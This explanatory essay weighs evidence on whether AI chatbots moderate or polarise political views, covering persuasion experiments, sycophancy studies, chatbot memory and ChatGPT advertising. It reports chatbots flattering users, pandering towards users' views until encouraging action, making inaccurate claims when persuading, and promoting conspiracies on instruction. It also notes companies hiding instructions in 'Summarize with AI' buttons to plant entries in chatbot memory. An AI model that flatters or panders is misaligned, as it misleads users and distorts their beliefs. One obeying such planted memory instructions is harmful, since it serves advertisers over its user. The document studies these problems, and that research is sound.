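A hardliner at 9 who gets a mildly conservative reply moves towards the centre, while a centrist who gets the same reply moves slightly to the right. Burn-Murdoch reported this pattern for Grok. A hardliner whose chatbot agrees with them doesn't move. They move further from the centre only if the chatbot is more extreme than they are.

Rosen-Birch calls the weighting arbitrary, but the choice of 20% affects only the size of the shift, and the direction depends entirely on where the chatbot's reply lies. If the reply counted for 5%, the user at 9 who received a reply at 2 would end at 8.65 instead of 7.6, which is still a move towards the centre.

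The more serious problem is that using any positive weight means assuming that the reply persuades people. Some users will ignore what a chatbot tells them about immigration, so their weight should be zero. Others may resent it and move the other way. The rule allows for neither, so if a chatbot gave everybody the same answer, the population would appear to converge, with everyone a fifth closer to that answer, even if nobody had read it. The analysis can therefore show how chatbots' replies compare with people's opinions, but it can't show that the replies change those opinions.

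From Arse to Elbow asks why Burn-Murdoch's charts don't show most people gathering in the middle if chatbots moderate opinion. The blog takes this as a sign that chatbots marginalise unusual opinions more than they bring people together. But the rule is enough to explain the pattern, because when 80% of each estimate is the person's original opinion, a population that starts in two camps will still be in two camps afterwards, slightly closer together. The shape of the charts is therefore very weak evidence about the influence of chatbots either way.

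The rule also doesn't account for approving replies making the Stanford participants more certain. If politics works the same way, a user at 9 whose chatbot agrees might become more certain or drift towards 10, but under the rule that user stays at exactly 9.

### The persuasion study behind the 20%

Burn-Murdoch justified the weighting by citing a persuasion experiment published in *Science* in December 2025. Rosen-Birch replied that the experiment "does not even remotely use or justify any such methodology". It is correct that the experiment did not use the method, but a little harsh to say that it does not even remotely justify it, because the results make 20% a plausible figure, though for a different kind of conversation.

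The preprint version of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Ben Tappin, one of the two lead authors, later questioned what the Stanford experiments should be compared with. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot, and then rated the statements again. The chatbot's instructions were to persuade them of a particular position, chosen in advance from a politically balanced list of 707. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

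Compared with the control group, participants moved towards the chatbot's position by 9.4 points on average, and those who had disagreed with it at the start moved by 15.2 points. The researchers also estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move participants by 15.9 points overall, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5.

Burn-Murdoch's rule needs each shift as a share of the distance between the person and the chatbot. None of these figures is given that way, but they can be roughly converted. Suppose an opponent starts at 25 and the chatbot argues for 100. A shift of 15.2 points then covers about 20% of the 75-point gap. For someone who starts at 50, the average shift of 9.4 points covers about 19%. These starting points are only illustrations, and Burn-Murdoch may have reached the figure another way, but 20% is a reasonable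 estimate of how much of the gap these chatbots closed.

However, these chatbots were told to persuade people, unlike the ones in Burn-Murdoch's analysis. They were most persuasive when told to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. An ordinary chatbot that sets out the case for and against a wealth tax probably has less influence than one that spends nine minutes piling up evidence for it, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure the influence of ordinary chatbots.

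People also often read one chatbot answer and stop. In the experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model, and the figure for GPT-4.5 was 52%. These results imply that a single message moved people by about seven points, which is still substantial, but the message had been written to persuade.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. If Burn-Murdoch's 20% faded at the same rate, it would fall to about 8%, and the user at 9 who got a reply at 2 would end up at about 8.5. But many people use chatbots every week, so later conversations might renew the effect before it wore off. The experiment can't show whether they would, because nobody in it had more than a couple of these conversations.

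Another weakness is the use of a single weight for every topic. In a parallel experiment before an American presidential election, chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and moved voters by only "a couple of percentage points", one of the researchers told Scientific American. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, and largest in a group who discussed a Massachusetts ballot on legalising psychedelics. People presumably have firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics. A rule that shifts everyone's views by the same fraction will overestimate the change on the most divisive subjects, which matter most to an argument about polarisation.

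Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that their results would carry over to ordinary life, because it's unclear whether people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot unpaid. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that outside experiments it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots". *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper by political scientists, predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that AI will reinforce existing habits more than it changes them.

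This objection is a bigger problem for political campaigns than for Burn-Murdoch's argument. A campaign has to get sceptical voters to talk to its chatbot, whereas the users he has in mind are already asking questions. Matthews cites an OpenAI study in which about half of ChatGPT use consisted of asking for information or advice. But medical or cooking questions won't moderate anyone's politics, so the overall effect depends on how many questions are political and who asks them. If people with extreme opinions are less likely to consult a chatbot about politics, or to trust it, the people Burn-Murdoch expects to move furthest would be the hardest to reach.

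The experiment also complicates Williams's hope that persuasive chatbots will spread expert knowledge, because the methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions overall, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16%. The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive, since telling a model to make things up did not significantly increase its effect. They were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

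### Simulated users and flattery

Rosen-Birch's other main complaint is that the analysis used language models to simulate people. He argues that a model's apparent change of mind is a poor guide to a human's, partly because models tend towards agreement and consensus. He considers the method unproven, though researchers are interested in using simulated people to supplement surveys.

By his own account, though, Burn-Murdoch applied a formula to the simulated users' initial opinions and the chatbots' replies, rather than relying on the users to change their minds. An overly agreeable simulated user would therefore not have affected the result directly. The simulation could still have distorted the replies, because a chatbot responds to the way people write. Someone who believes that an election was stolen might open with a sarcastic remark, a link or a leading question. A model playing that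 person may instead state the belief clearly and politely, and get a more balanced answer.

Burn-Murdoch says his result holds after allowing for sycophancy, while Rosen-Birch says the column ignores it completely. Rosen-Birch seems to go too far. Half of the simulated users were told what they believed, which gave the chatbots something to agree with, so comparing the two halves should show how much the chatbots adjust their replies to match the user's views. The test is limited because the chatbots did not have months of earlier conversation to draw on. Matthews thinks serious sycophancy mostly affects a minority of users who have given a chatbot a lot of context, but is unsure.

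The study *AI Pandering* had a similar design but reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. It also used language models to play people with various political views, who talked to chatbots about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. These simulated users did not state their ideology, so the chatbots had to infer it. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations. Depending on the user, they also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest with users who held extreme views.

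The two results are compatible because *AI Pandering* measured how far chatbots shift their answers towards the user's view, while Burn-Murdoch estimated where those answers end up. Suppose a chatbot would normally answer at 1 on the scale from −10 to 10, but answers at 5 when it realises that the user is at 9. It has pandered by four points and is still four points more moderate than the user. Under the 80/20 rule, that user ends at 8.2, compared with 7.4 if the chatbot had not pandered.

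The two studies lead to different expectations about longer conversations, however. *AI Pandering* found that chatbots quickly began bending towards users' views, and that this sometimes escalated until they were encouraging users to act on those views. If replies keep moving towards the user, the gap between them and the user's views, which produces the moderating effect in Burn-Murdoch's analysis, will shrink, perhaps fastest with extreme users. Both studies used simulated users, so neither can establish how chatbots affect real ones.

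### Who decides where the centre is?

Even if chatbots do move people in the way Burn-Murdoch described, the effect wouldn't obviously be good. Several of his critics were more concerned about that than about his method.

The argument depends partly on what counts as extreme. The blogger behind From Arse to Elbow discussed the data with Burn-Murdoch on Bluesky and came away believing that the survey questions had been chosen to bring out differences between Democrats and Republicans. On the resulting scale, the blog says, the far-left position was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, a nudge "away from the extremes" would include moving a fairly conventional Democrat to the right. The direction of the results would stay the same, but "moderating" would be a much less appropriate word for some of them.

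The column also treats moderate opinions as if they were expert opinions, but the two often differ. Experts on vaccines do not take a middle position on whether vaccines cause autism. From Arse to Elbow gives the example of climate change, where news organisations weakened public understanding of the expert consensus by balancing scientists against lobbyists. On such questions, a chatbot that follows the experts will be at one end of the range of opinion. On others, such as how much a country should tax inheritance, experts can estimate the consequences but can't say which of them people ought to prefer, so a chatbot that steers users towards the centre isn't correcting a mistake.

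Even where there is a consensus, it may be wrong. Matthews, who likes the idea of a converging technology, gives an example from American television. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. A few years later, the same views were acceptable on television. Someone who asked in 1961 for a moderate view of segregation in Alabama would have been given a bad one. Williams also accepts that experts are sometimes wrong and that it could be dangerous if people's views became less diverse. Vox adds that if everyone gets the same answer, experts' honest mistakes could become harder to notice and correct.

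Supporters can reply that chatbots should be compared with what people would otherwise read, which for many is social media, rather than with an ideal public debate. This is persuasive for claims about vaccines and rigged elections, where chatbots' answers are plainly better than much of what circulates online. It is less persuasive for disputes about values, where the complaint isn't about accuracy.

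Other critics were more worried about who controls the answers. Roper, writing in South Africa's *Financial Mail*, argues that people have exchanged one set of media owners for another, and that AI companies care less about challenging the powerful than the average news organisation does. A commenter on Language Log pointed out that large models usually run in corporate data centres, which makes censorship possible, but had seen no evidence of it. Nama (2026) argues in *The myth of digital neutrality* that social media scattered power chaotically and that AI is concentrating it again.

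The evidence on how much owners control their chatbots' politics is mixed. Grok contradicted Musk about the shooting in Minneapolis, and Vox argues that it's hard to put a political slant into a model without making it worse at the work customers pay for. In Asia Times, the economics writer Noah Smith similarly thinks that AI companies have trouble passing on their own politics, and that their models will make opinion more moderate. But From Arse to Elbow points out that Burn-Murdoch's results count against this, because the one chatbot that leaned to the right was Musk's. In July 2025 a faulty update also altered Grok's politics for all its users at once and led it to call itself "MechaHitler". That episode is one reason Rosen-Birch objects to the label "centre-right".

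Chatbots can also persuade people without being right or moderate. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models can do this when instructed to mislead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can now do better than skilled human persuaders. Burn-Murdoch found that the main chatbots reject conspiracy theories, but that describes how companies had set them up in early 2026, and the companies can change that setup.

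Having two centres would also limit how far chatbots could bring people together. A conservative at 6 and a liberal at −6, for example, are 12 points apart. If both use a chatbot whose replies lie at 0, the 80/20 rule reduces the gap to 9.6. If the conservative picks one at 3 and the liberal picks one at −3, the gap only falls to 10.8. Americans already choose news channels by their politics, and they could come to choose chatbots the same way.

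The same arithmetic shows why it matters more who controls a chatbot than who controls a newspaper columnist. Under Burn-Murdoch's rule, if a company moved its chatbot's replies three points to the right, every user would end up 0.6 points further right than they otherwise would have. Each user would see only their own conversations, and few would have reason to suspect that the answers had changed.

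## Can chatbots both flatter people and moderate their politics?

Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) put the Stanford study and Burn-Murdoch's column side by side in April. The two seem at first to conflict, because a chatbot that always took the user's side would presumably tell extremists they were right.

The two findings are compatible. A chatbot can approve of how someone behaved and still contradict them about vaccines. In one large experiment, an ordinary chatbot flattered people and also made their decisions more similar. But most of those decisions had little to do with politics. In the largest comparable test on political opinions, ordinary chatbots changed people's minds without narrowing the gap between the parties.

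### Approval, agreement and facts

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his sister laughed when he said the 2020 election was stolen, so he walked out of her birthday dinner. He adds that voters should have to show photo ID. The chatbot might reply that it hurts to be laughed at in front of family, and that leaving was a reasonable way to avoid a row. It might agree with him about photo ID, then add that courts and recounts found no fraud large enough to change the result.

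This reply approves of the man's conduct, agrees with his political opinion and states a fact that he disputes. Cheng and colleagues would count it as endorsing his action, while Burn-Murdoch would count it as rejecting a conspiracy theory. After reading it, the man might be a little less sure about the fraud and less inclined to ring his sister.

Models can also learn these behaviours separately. Ye and colleagues cite work by Vennemeyer and others, who found that models represent agreement and praise distinctly and that researchers can increase or decrease either without changing the other. Training a chatbot to stop conceding false claims may therefore not reduce how much it praises people.

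### Chatbots told to change people's minds

The best-known evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their reasons and rate their belief from 0 to 100. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo these answers and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the person that the theory was wrong. Each conversation had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes. A control group talked to a chatbot about an unrelated topic.

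Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Treated participants lost about a fifth of their original belief in both, and the effect in the first experiment had not measurably faded two months later. That effect was smaller, about six points, among people who rated the theory as most important to their worldview.

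Those figures come from the original article, which later needed correcting. In 2026 Meagan Phelan, communications director of *Science*, explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The main finding looks sound. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September cover 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190, and still show a fall of about 20%. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

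Later experiments extended the method to more political beliefs. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. Chatbots that fact-checked each person's claims reduced confidence in those claims, most of all among the firmest believers. Appealing to people's values worked about as well as plain information. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that the method also works on much older prejudices. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes.

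In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot told to argue for or against it. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially, and participants trusted AI more after talking to the one that promoted the theory. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

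Brady and Finkel use this dependence on instructions to criticize the *Financial Times* column, pointing out that the encouraging results come from chatbots designed to challenge people with evidence. That is a fair description of the conspiracy experiments, and a good reason not to assume that everyday chatbots are as persuasive. Their point doesn't affect Burn-Murdoch's findings about the replies themselves, because he tested chatbots without telling them to challenge anyone.

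### Chatbots told to flatter

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite instruction in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version told to validate their views, another with one told to question them, and a third with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. In the second experiment, 1,019 participants discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with GPT-5.

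People who talked to the flattering chatbot became more extreme in their opinions and more certain of them, while the challenging chatbot had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the flattering chatbot and thought it unbiased, but saw the challenging one as highly biased.

The standard models, which were given no instructions, are the closest to what people use at home. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that these models had no effect on political attitudes, and that the instructed ones changed them only in some cases. The research is therefore good evidence of what a more flattering chatbot could do to political opinion, but little evidence that ordinary chatbots were already doing it.

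The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, while others praised or disagreed without giving facts. One-sided facts were the main cause of more extreme opinions, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. For the man who left the birthday dinner, this suggests that the evidence in the reply would affect his view of the election more than its kind words would.

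### Ordinary chatbots and everyday decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the most direct test of whether a chatbot can flatter and moderate at the same time. In March 2026, they had 1,510 American adults each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest, how much money to give a stranger, or whether to support a policy that raised incomes but caused inflation. The participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions without help, some after talking to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, and some after talking to a version told to help them feel confident in their leaning. The conversations lasted about three minutes.

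The ordinary version was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's choices varied). That was roughly a fifth of the gap without a chatbot, which was about 1.03 standard deviations. The more flattering version raised supporting considerations 77% of the time and did not significantly change the gap.

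Few experts had expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. The most likely explanation is that people learned from the chatbot. Someone leaning towards a risky investment has probably already thought of the reasons for it, so the arguments against it are more likely to be new. When a decision had a correct answer, people also made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot.

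The table compares these results with those of Rathje and colleagues.

| Chatbot | Political attitudes (Rathje and colleagues) | Everyday decisions (Conlon and Schwardmann) |
|---|---|---|
| Told to challenge the user | Less extreme | Not tested |
| Ordinary | No effect | Closer together |
| Told to flatter the user | More extreme | No significant effect |

In both studies, adding flattery pushed people away from the middle, but the studies differed in where the ordinary chatbot left them. Most of the everyday decisions had little to do with anyone's identity, and a chatbot could easily supply a consideration that people had missed, whereas people have usually heard the main arguments about abortion many times. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may be more powerful on subjects closer to people's identities.

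Their participants also rated the extra-flattering chatbot as slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, while the Stanford study found that people prefer flattery. The findings may be compatible, because the Stanford participants compared flattery with disapproval, whereas these participants compared the extra-flattering chatbot with one that already agreed with people most of the time. People may like some flattery without wanting more than current products provide.

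### Ordinary chatbots and politics

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is the best test of Burn-Murdoch's conclusion. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six popular models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Most discussed policy proposals on subjects such as tax, climate and voting, or on how chatbots should behave, while a control group talked about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade. The researchers compared the results with those of earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree.

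The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of people who discussed US political issues said talking to the chatbot had changed their views. Average opinion on the proposals also tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls, which is mildly reassuring about the quality of the chatbot's influence.

But the polls had brought people closer together, and the chatbots did not. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls, on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chatbot conversations, it widened by 0.03 points, effectively no change. The overall spread of opinions on US political issues narrowed by 0.13 points in the polls and widened by 0.11 after the chatbot conversations, though that widening did not differ significantly from the change in the control group.

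This is a serious problem for the column's conclusion about people. If everyone had moved a fifth of the way towards similar answers, the gap between the parties should have shrunk noticeably. The models also had much the same influence, despite the difference Burn-Murdoch found between Grok and its competitors. The comparison is imperfect because half of the 12 topics concerned chatbots, which don't divide Americans along party lines as tax does, and because a deliberative poll involves people far more deeply than a short chat.

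A British experiment shows how a chatbot can influence people without moderating all of them. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some then discussed the question aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their views without a chatbot. The model moved opinion towards feminism even when the researchers gave it no position to defend. That shift would moderate people who thought feminism had gone much too far but make those at the other end more extreme.

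Frantzi and colleagues also found that flattery, which occurred in nearly every conversation, was associated with how people experienced the conversation but not with changes of opinion. This agrees with Rathje's third experiment, but it is weaker evidence because there were so few conversations without flattery for comparison.

A more confident user also doesn't necessarily know more. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people a puzzle in which they had to discover a hidden rule by testing examples. An unmodified GPT model made them more confident without bringing them closer to the answer. Many people approach such puzzles by testing only examples that fit their first guess, and an agreeable chatbot may encourage this habit.

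### What memory could change

In most of these experiments, the chatbot started with little or no information about the person. But commercial chatbots increasingly store details from earlier conversations and use them to shape later replies. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes the first systematic attempts to measure the effects of this.

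In one study, researchers at MIT and Penn State used the interactions of 38 people to compare models with and without memory. Memory made the models more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear. The models also mirrored users' values and politics, for example by presenting a news update from the user's political perspective. Penn State says this political mirroring increased when the model could accurately infer a user's views from the conversation.

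People may not realise how much a chatbot has stored. Another group examined 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 people. The system had created 96% of them without being asked. The memories included people's goals, intentions and beliefs, and 28% contained information that European privacy law treats as sensitive.

Outsiders can also tamper with these memories. Microsoft found 31 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons so that a user's chatbot would remember the company as a trusted source or recommend its products first. A political group could presumably do the same, though CJR reports only commercial examples.

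Memory could weaken any moderating effect without making a chatbot extreme. Burn-Murdoch's 80/20 rule gives an idea of how much. Suppose a user starts at 9, on the far right, and the effects don't fade. After five conversations with a chatbot whose replies stay at 2, the user would be at about 4.3. If each reply were instead one point closer to the centre than the user's current view, the user would still be at 8.

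Companies may well let users move a chatbot away from the political centre. Sam Altman said in August 2025 that ChatGPT should take a middle position by default, but that users should be able to "push it pretty far" in either direction. The evidence so far is about what chatbots write, and the study that compared models with and without memory was small. According to the Tow Center, nobody had directly tested how personalisation affects which news and news sources people see.

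Longer studies also suggest that some effects last longer than others. In the conspiracy experiments, changes in belief lasted at least two months. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Americans felt warmer towards the other party after talking to chatbots that played its supporters, but most of the effect disappeared within a week. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people for three weeks as they discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering chatbot. They felt good after each conversation but became no more intellectually humble and no more connected to the people in their lives. None of these studies measured how months of conversation with a personalised chatbot affect someone's politics.

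### Which explanation fits best?

Differences in the chatbots' instructions explain much of the disagreement among the experiments on people, since a chatbot told to debunk has the opposite effect to one told to flatter. They can't explain why the main findings of the Stanford study and the *Financial Times* differ, because both describe the replies of ordinary chatbots.

The difference in subject matter explains more. A model can learn from its training data that vaccines don't cause autism, but not who was right in a dispute at a birthday dinner. Even so, the chatbots in *AI Pandering* also shifted towards users' views on elections and vaccines. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral decisions, or between those with and without a correct answer.

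The best-supported explanation is that Stanford measured approval of people's conduct, while Burn-Murdoch measured the political position of replies. A reply can be flattering by the first measure and moderate by the second, and the everyday decisions show that an ordinary chatbot can be both in the same conversation. Rathje's third experiment, in which warm words and selective facts affected people differently, suggests why.

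However, this explanation only reconciles the findings about what chatbots write. It does not support Burn-Murdoch's further claim that people's politics become more moderate, and the results of Hewitt and colleagues count against that claim. The approval can also still do harm, because a chatbot that gives someone accurate information about an election can also give them bad advice about their sister.

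### An experiment that would settle it

A better test would follow people using their own chatbots for their own purposes. Researchers could recruit regular users and assign them at random to one of three groups for, say, eight weeks:

- **Normal use:** people keep using their usual chatbot, with its memory on.
- **No memory:** people use the same chatbot with memory and personalisation turned off.
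- **No chatbot:** people accept a payment to stop using chatbots altogether.

The researchers would survey everyone's political opinions, factual beliefs and feelings about the other party at the start, every two weeks, and two months after the end. They would also ask about recent quarrels and, where possible, check with the other person whether anyone had apologized. Conversations that participants agreed to share would show how often people discuss politics in them. None of the experiments above can show this because the researchers chose the topics.

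The study would have to be large. Detecting a change in the gap between two political camps takes about four times as many people as detecting a change of the same size in an overall average. A standard calculation gives roughly 1,300 people per group, or nearly 4,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a change as large as the one Conlon and Schwardmann found. Accounting for people's answers in the first survey would reduce that number, but dropouts would increase it, and an effect half as large would require four times as many people.

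The experiment would also be hard to run. Search engines now put AI answers above their results, so few people could avoid chatbots completely, and the heaviest users might refuse to give them up. Companies could change their models halfway through. But the results would be easy to interpret. If the people without chatbots ended up further apart politically and readier to apologise, then Burn-Murdoch and the Stanford team would both be right.

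## Are chatbots repeating the history of social media?

The comparison between chatbots and social media is mainly about incentives. A company earns more when people use its product more, so it tracks engagement (how much and how often they use it) and keeps the changes that increase it. Because people engage with whatever pleases or provokes them, the product gradually becomes more pleasing or provocative, which can cause harm that nobody intended.

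Suppose a company tries a slightly more agreeable chatbot on half of its users. The next day 61% of them come back, compared with 60% of the others, so the company releases the new version to everyone. After 20 such decisions, the chatbot may flatter people far more than the original did, although nobody at the company proposed flattering them.

In the closing paragraph of the Stanford study, Cheng and colleagues draw a lesson from the social media era, that developers must look beyond users' immediate satisfaction to protect their long-term wellbeing. The computer scientist Ishtiaque Ahmed told NPR that chatbots and social media both create "addictive, personalized feedback loops", according to Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026). The timing also encouraged the comparison. Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta on 24 and 25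 March, and *Science* published the study on 26 March. The Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) covered the study and the verdicts together.

The comparison with social media is a useful warning about incentives, but it is less helpful in explaining why chatbots flatter people now, because they were doing so before they carried any advertising.

### From ranked feeds to chatbot advertising

Brady and Finkel, who study management and psychology at Northwestern University, made the argument most fully in their reply to the *Financial Times* column. They begin in 2009, when Facebook stopped showing posts in chronological order and began sorting them by popularity. Twitter and YouTube later did something similar. All three companies sold advertising, so they wanted people to stay longer. Posts that expressed moral outrage or attacked another group held people's attention.

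The feeds also changed what people wrote. Someone who posts an angry message and gets a lot of likes learns to post another. Other users then see opinions more extreme than most people hold, and come to think their fellow citizens are more hostile than they are. In this account, the companies wanted engagement, and polarisation was an unintended by-product.

Brady and Finkel expect advertising to have a similar effect on chatbots, which already tend to tell users what they want to hear. A company that needs long and frequent conversations has little reason to make its chatbot contradict users. Brady and Finkel predict that chatbots will validate users' political grievances, leaving users surer of their own views and more contemptuous of other people's.

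They anticipate the objection that a chatbot is not a social network. They answer that the business model matters, not the technology, since advertisers pay for attention on both, as they did with broadcast television.

Television is an awkward example for Brady and Finkel because advertising also paid for the three American networks of the 1960s, which Dylan Matthews uses as his model of a technology that gave everybody much the same account of the world. Each network had to send one programme to the whole country, so it did best by offending as few viewers as possible. Advertising seems to have divided people only once companies could show each person something different. A chatbot can do that even more easily than a feed, so the prediction may still be right. But the technology matters more than Brady and Finkel allow.

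### How much does ChatGPT earn from advertising?

Brady and Finkel's figures for ChatGPT are mostly accurate. They write that OpenAI announced an advertising test in January 2026 and, within six weeks of its launch in February, was earning over $100 million a year from more than 600 advertisers. Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026) confirms the revenue, and Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI ad pilot surpasses $100M run rate within weeks of launch* confirms the number of advertisers.

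They probably overstate the pilot's reach. They say ads were live for "hundreds of millions of users" by February, but Reuters reports that OpenAI had planned to show ads to some users in the United States.

"Annualised" revenue is what a business would earn in a year if it kept selling at its latest rate, not money it has already received. At $100 million a year, six weeks of advertising brings in less than $12 million.

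The business has grown quickly since then. On 31 August, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that annualised advertising revenue had reached $1 billion. By 22 October ads were available in 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), which still gave the August revenue figure.

| | Late March 2026 | End of August 2026 |
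|---|---|---|
| Annualised advertising revenue | Just over $100 million | $1 billion |
| Advertisers | More than 600 | Tens of thousands |
| Where ads appeared | United States | More than 40 countries |
| Approximate share of OpenAI's revenue | 0.4% | 2.5% |

The shares in the last row are rough because they compare advertising with the nearest available figures for the whole company. Those figures are an annualised $25 billion in February (The Daily Upside, *As Costs Mount, OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win*) and $40 billion in July (Sacra, an investment research company).

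OpenAI's advertising income was therefore ten times larger by August but still a small part of its total income. Google sells more than $80 billion of ads every quarter. OpenAI also seems to be behind its plans. According to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone*, it said in April that it expected $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026. To reach that, it would have to sell ads at more than five times its August rate for the rest of the year.

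OpenAI's advertising forecast may be a better guide to its incentives than its current advertising revenue, because a company that hopes to multiply its advertising income has a reason to design its products for that income in advance. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and advertising is a way to earn money from those who don't pay.

Google and Meta already depend on advertising. Brady and Finkel say that Google has told advertisers it plans to put ads in Gemini, and that Meta uses people's conversations with its AI assistant to target ads on its other platforms. If Brady and Finkel are right about how advertising changes a product, the effect should be easier to find at Google and Meta than at OpenAI.

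### Can advertising affect the answers?

OpenAI promised at the launch that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", and repeated this in August. It labels ads and keeps them separate from the answers, and says advertisers can't see people's private conversations.

The design supports a narrow reading of this promise, because one system writes the reply and another picks the ad. The second system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries, which it uses to look for matching ads. A language model also reads the conversation and suggests candidates. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, says the system also runs an auction among advertisers. EconoTimes adds that the chatbot can reply even if the advertising service fails. A shoe company that buys an ad is therefore not paying for praise of its shoes in the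 answer above it.

Brady and Finkel think this reassurance addresses the wrong risk. They expect dependence on engagement to affect decisions a company makes long before anyone types a question, such as which version of a model to release. They are not worried that an advertiser will change a particular reply. They compare OpenAI's promise to Facebook's assurance that its News Feed simply showed people what was most "relevant". A company could keep its ads and answers strictly separate and still train a chatbot to please people so that they come back and see more ads.

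This is a good reply, and OpenAI's history supports it. The company released its over-flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 partly because users in a trial had liked it. Users' preferences influenced which model the company released, as Brady and Finkel describe, with no advertiser involved.

But the same episode counts against blaming the business model. ChatGPT had no ads at the time, and the Stanford team finished its tests six months before ads arrived. Most of the models in the study were open-weight, so people can run them without seeing ads, and those models flattered users too. Preference training is enough to explain what the researchers measured. Advertising didn't create the problem, though it might make it worse.

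The way OpenAI charges for ads may also weaken the incentive. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or bid for results such as sales, instead of paying just to appear on the screen. A two-hour conversation about a quarrel with a sister is unlikely to lead to many sales, and Mobile Marketing Reads says that OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive subjects. Someone comparing accounting software is worth more to advertisers and presumably wants accurate answers.

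A conversation about a quarrel could still earn OpenAI money indirectly. A user who feels understood may return later to ask about software, when OpenAI could show an ad. In some countries, depending on the user's settings, OpenAI also uses information from outside the current conversation to select ads.

OpenAI says its measures of trust and overall experience stayed strong as it introduced ads in more countries. That is mildly reassuring about the ads but is weak evidence about flattery. Participants in the Stanford experiments trusted the flattering chatbot more than the critical one, so a chatbot's trust scores could rise as it became more sycophantic.

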